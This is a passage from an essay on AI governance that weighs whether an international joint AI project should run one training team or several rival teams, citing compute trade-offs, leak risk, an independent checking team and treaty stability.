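A joint project with a monopoly would have no competitors to compare its work with. Its board, made up mostly of politicians, could ask the builders whether they had chosen the right approach, but it would have nobody equally skilled to check their answer. A second team with its own budget and priorities might notice a mistake like Google's neglect of coding in 2025. Hausenloy and colleagues, who want the tightest control of all, concede that several independent groups would probably advance safety research faster.

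The case for splitting a project into rival teams is stronger if the project is far ahead of everyone else. Forethought imagines training runs up to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Two teams could then each have five times the compute a company would have used. The project would give up part of its lead for a second opinion when it could most easily spare it. If the project had only three times as much compute as a company, each team would have one and a half times as much, and small violations of a ban on outside training could erase that lead.

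### The best case for unity

A single team is the better choice when compute is the main shortage. In the invented example, two half-size runs produce a worse model than one full-size run, while spending a tenth of the budget on small experiments provides most of the variety that a second team would offer. A second complete team also means more people who could leak the method and a second copy of the model to guard.

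A single team also suits states that join in order to slow AI development, since competition between two teams would partly defeat that aim. If the team has members from every country, a government that leaves has less to take with it, whereas two national teams could resume their race as soon as the treaty failed.

A reasonable compromise is one large training run fed by many small experiments, with a checking team that the builders cannot overrule or deprive of compute. This does little to protect against the risk of committing the whole project to the wrong kind of model. Leicht would accept that risk because only one approach has reached the frontier so far. Petropoulos and colleagues would spend a quarter of their resources on basic research, partly to find other approaches. A project could also fund a small second building team to work on an unpopular approach, guarantee its budget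 for several years, and let it compete for the large run only if its experiments began to outperform the main approach.
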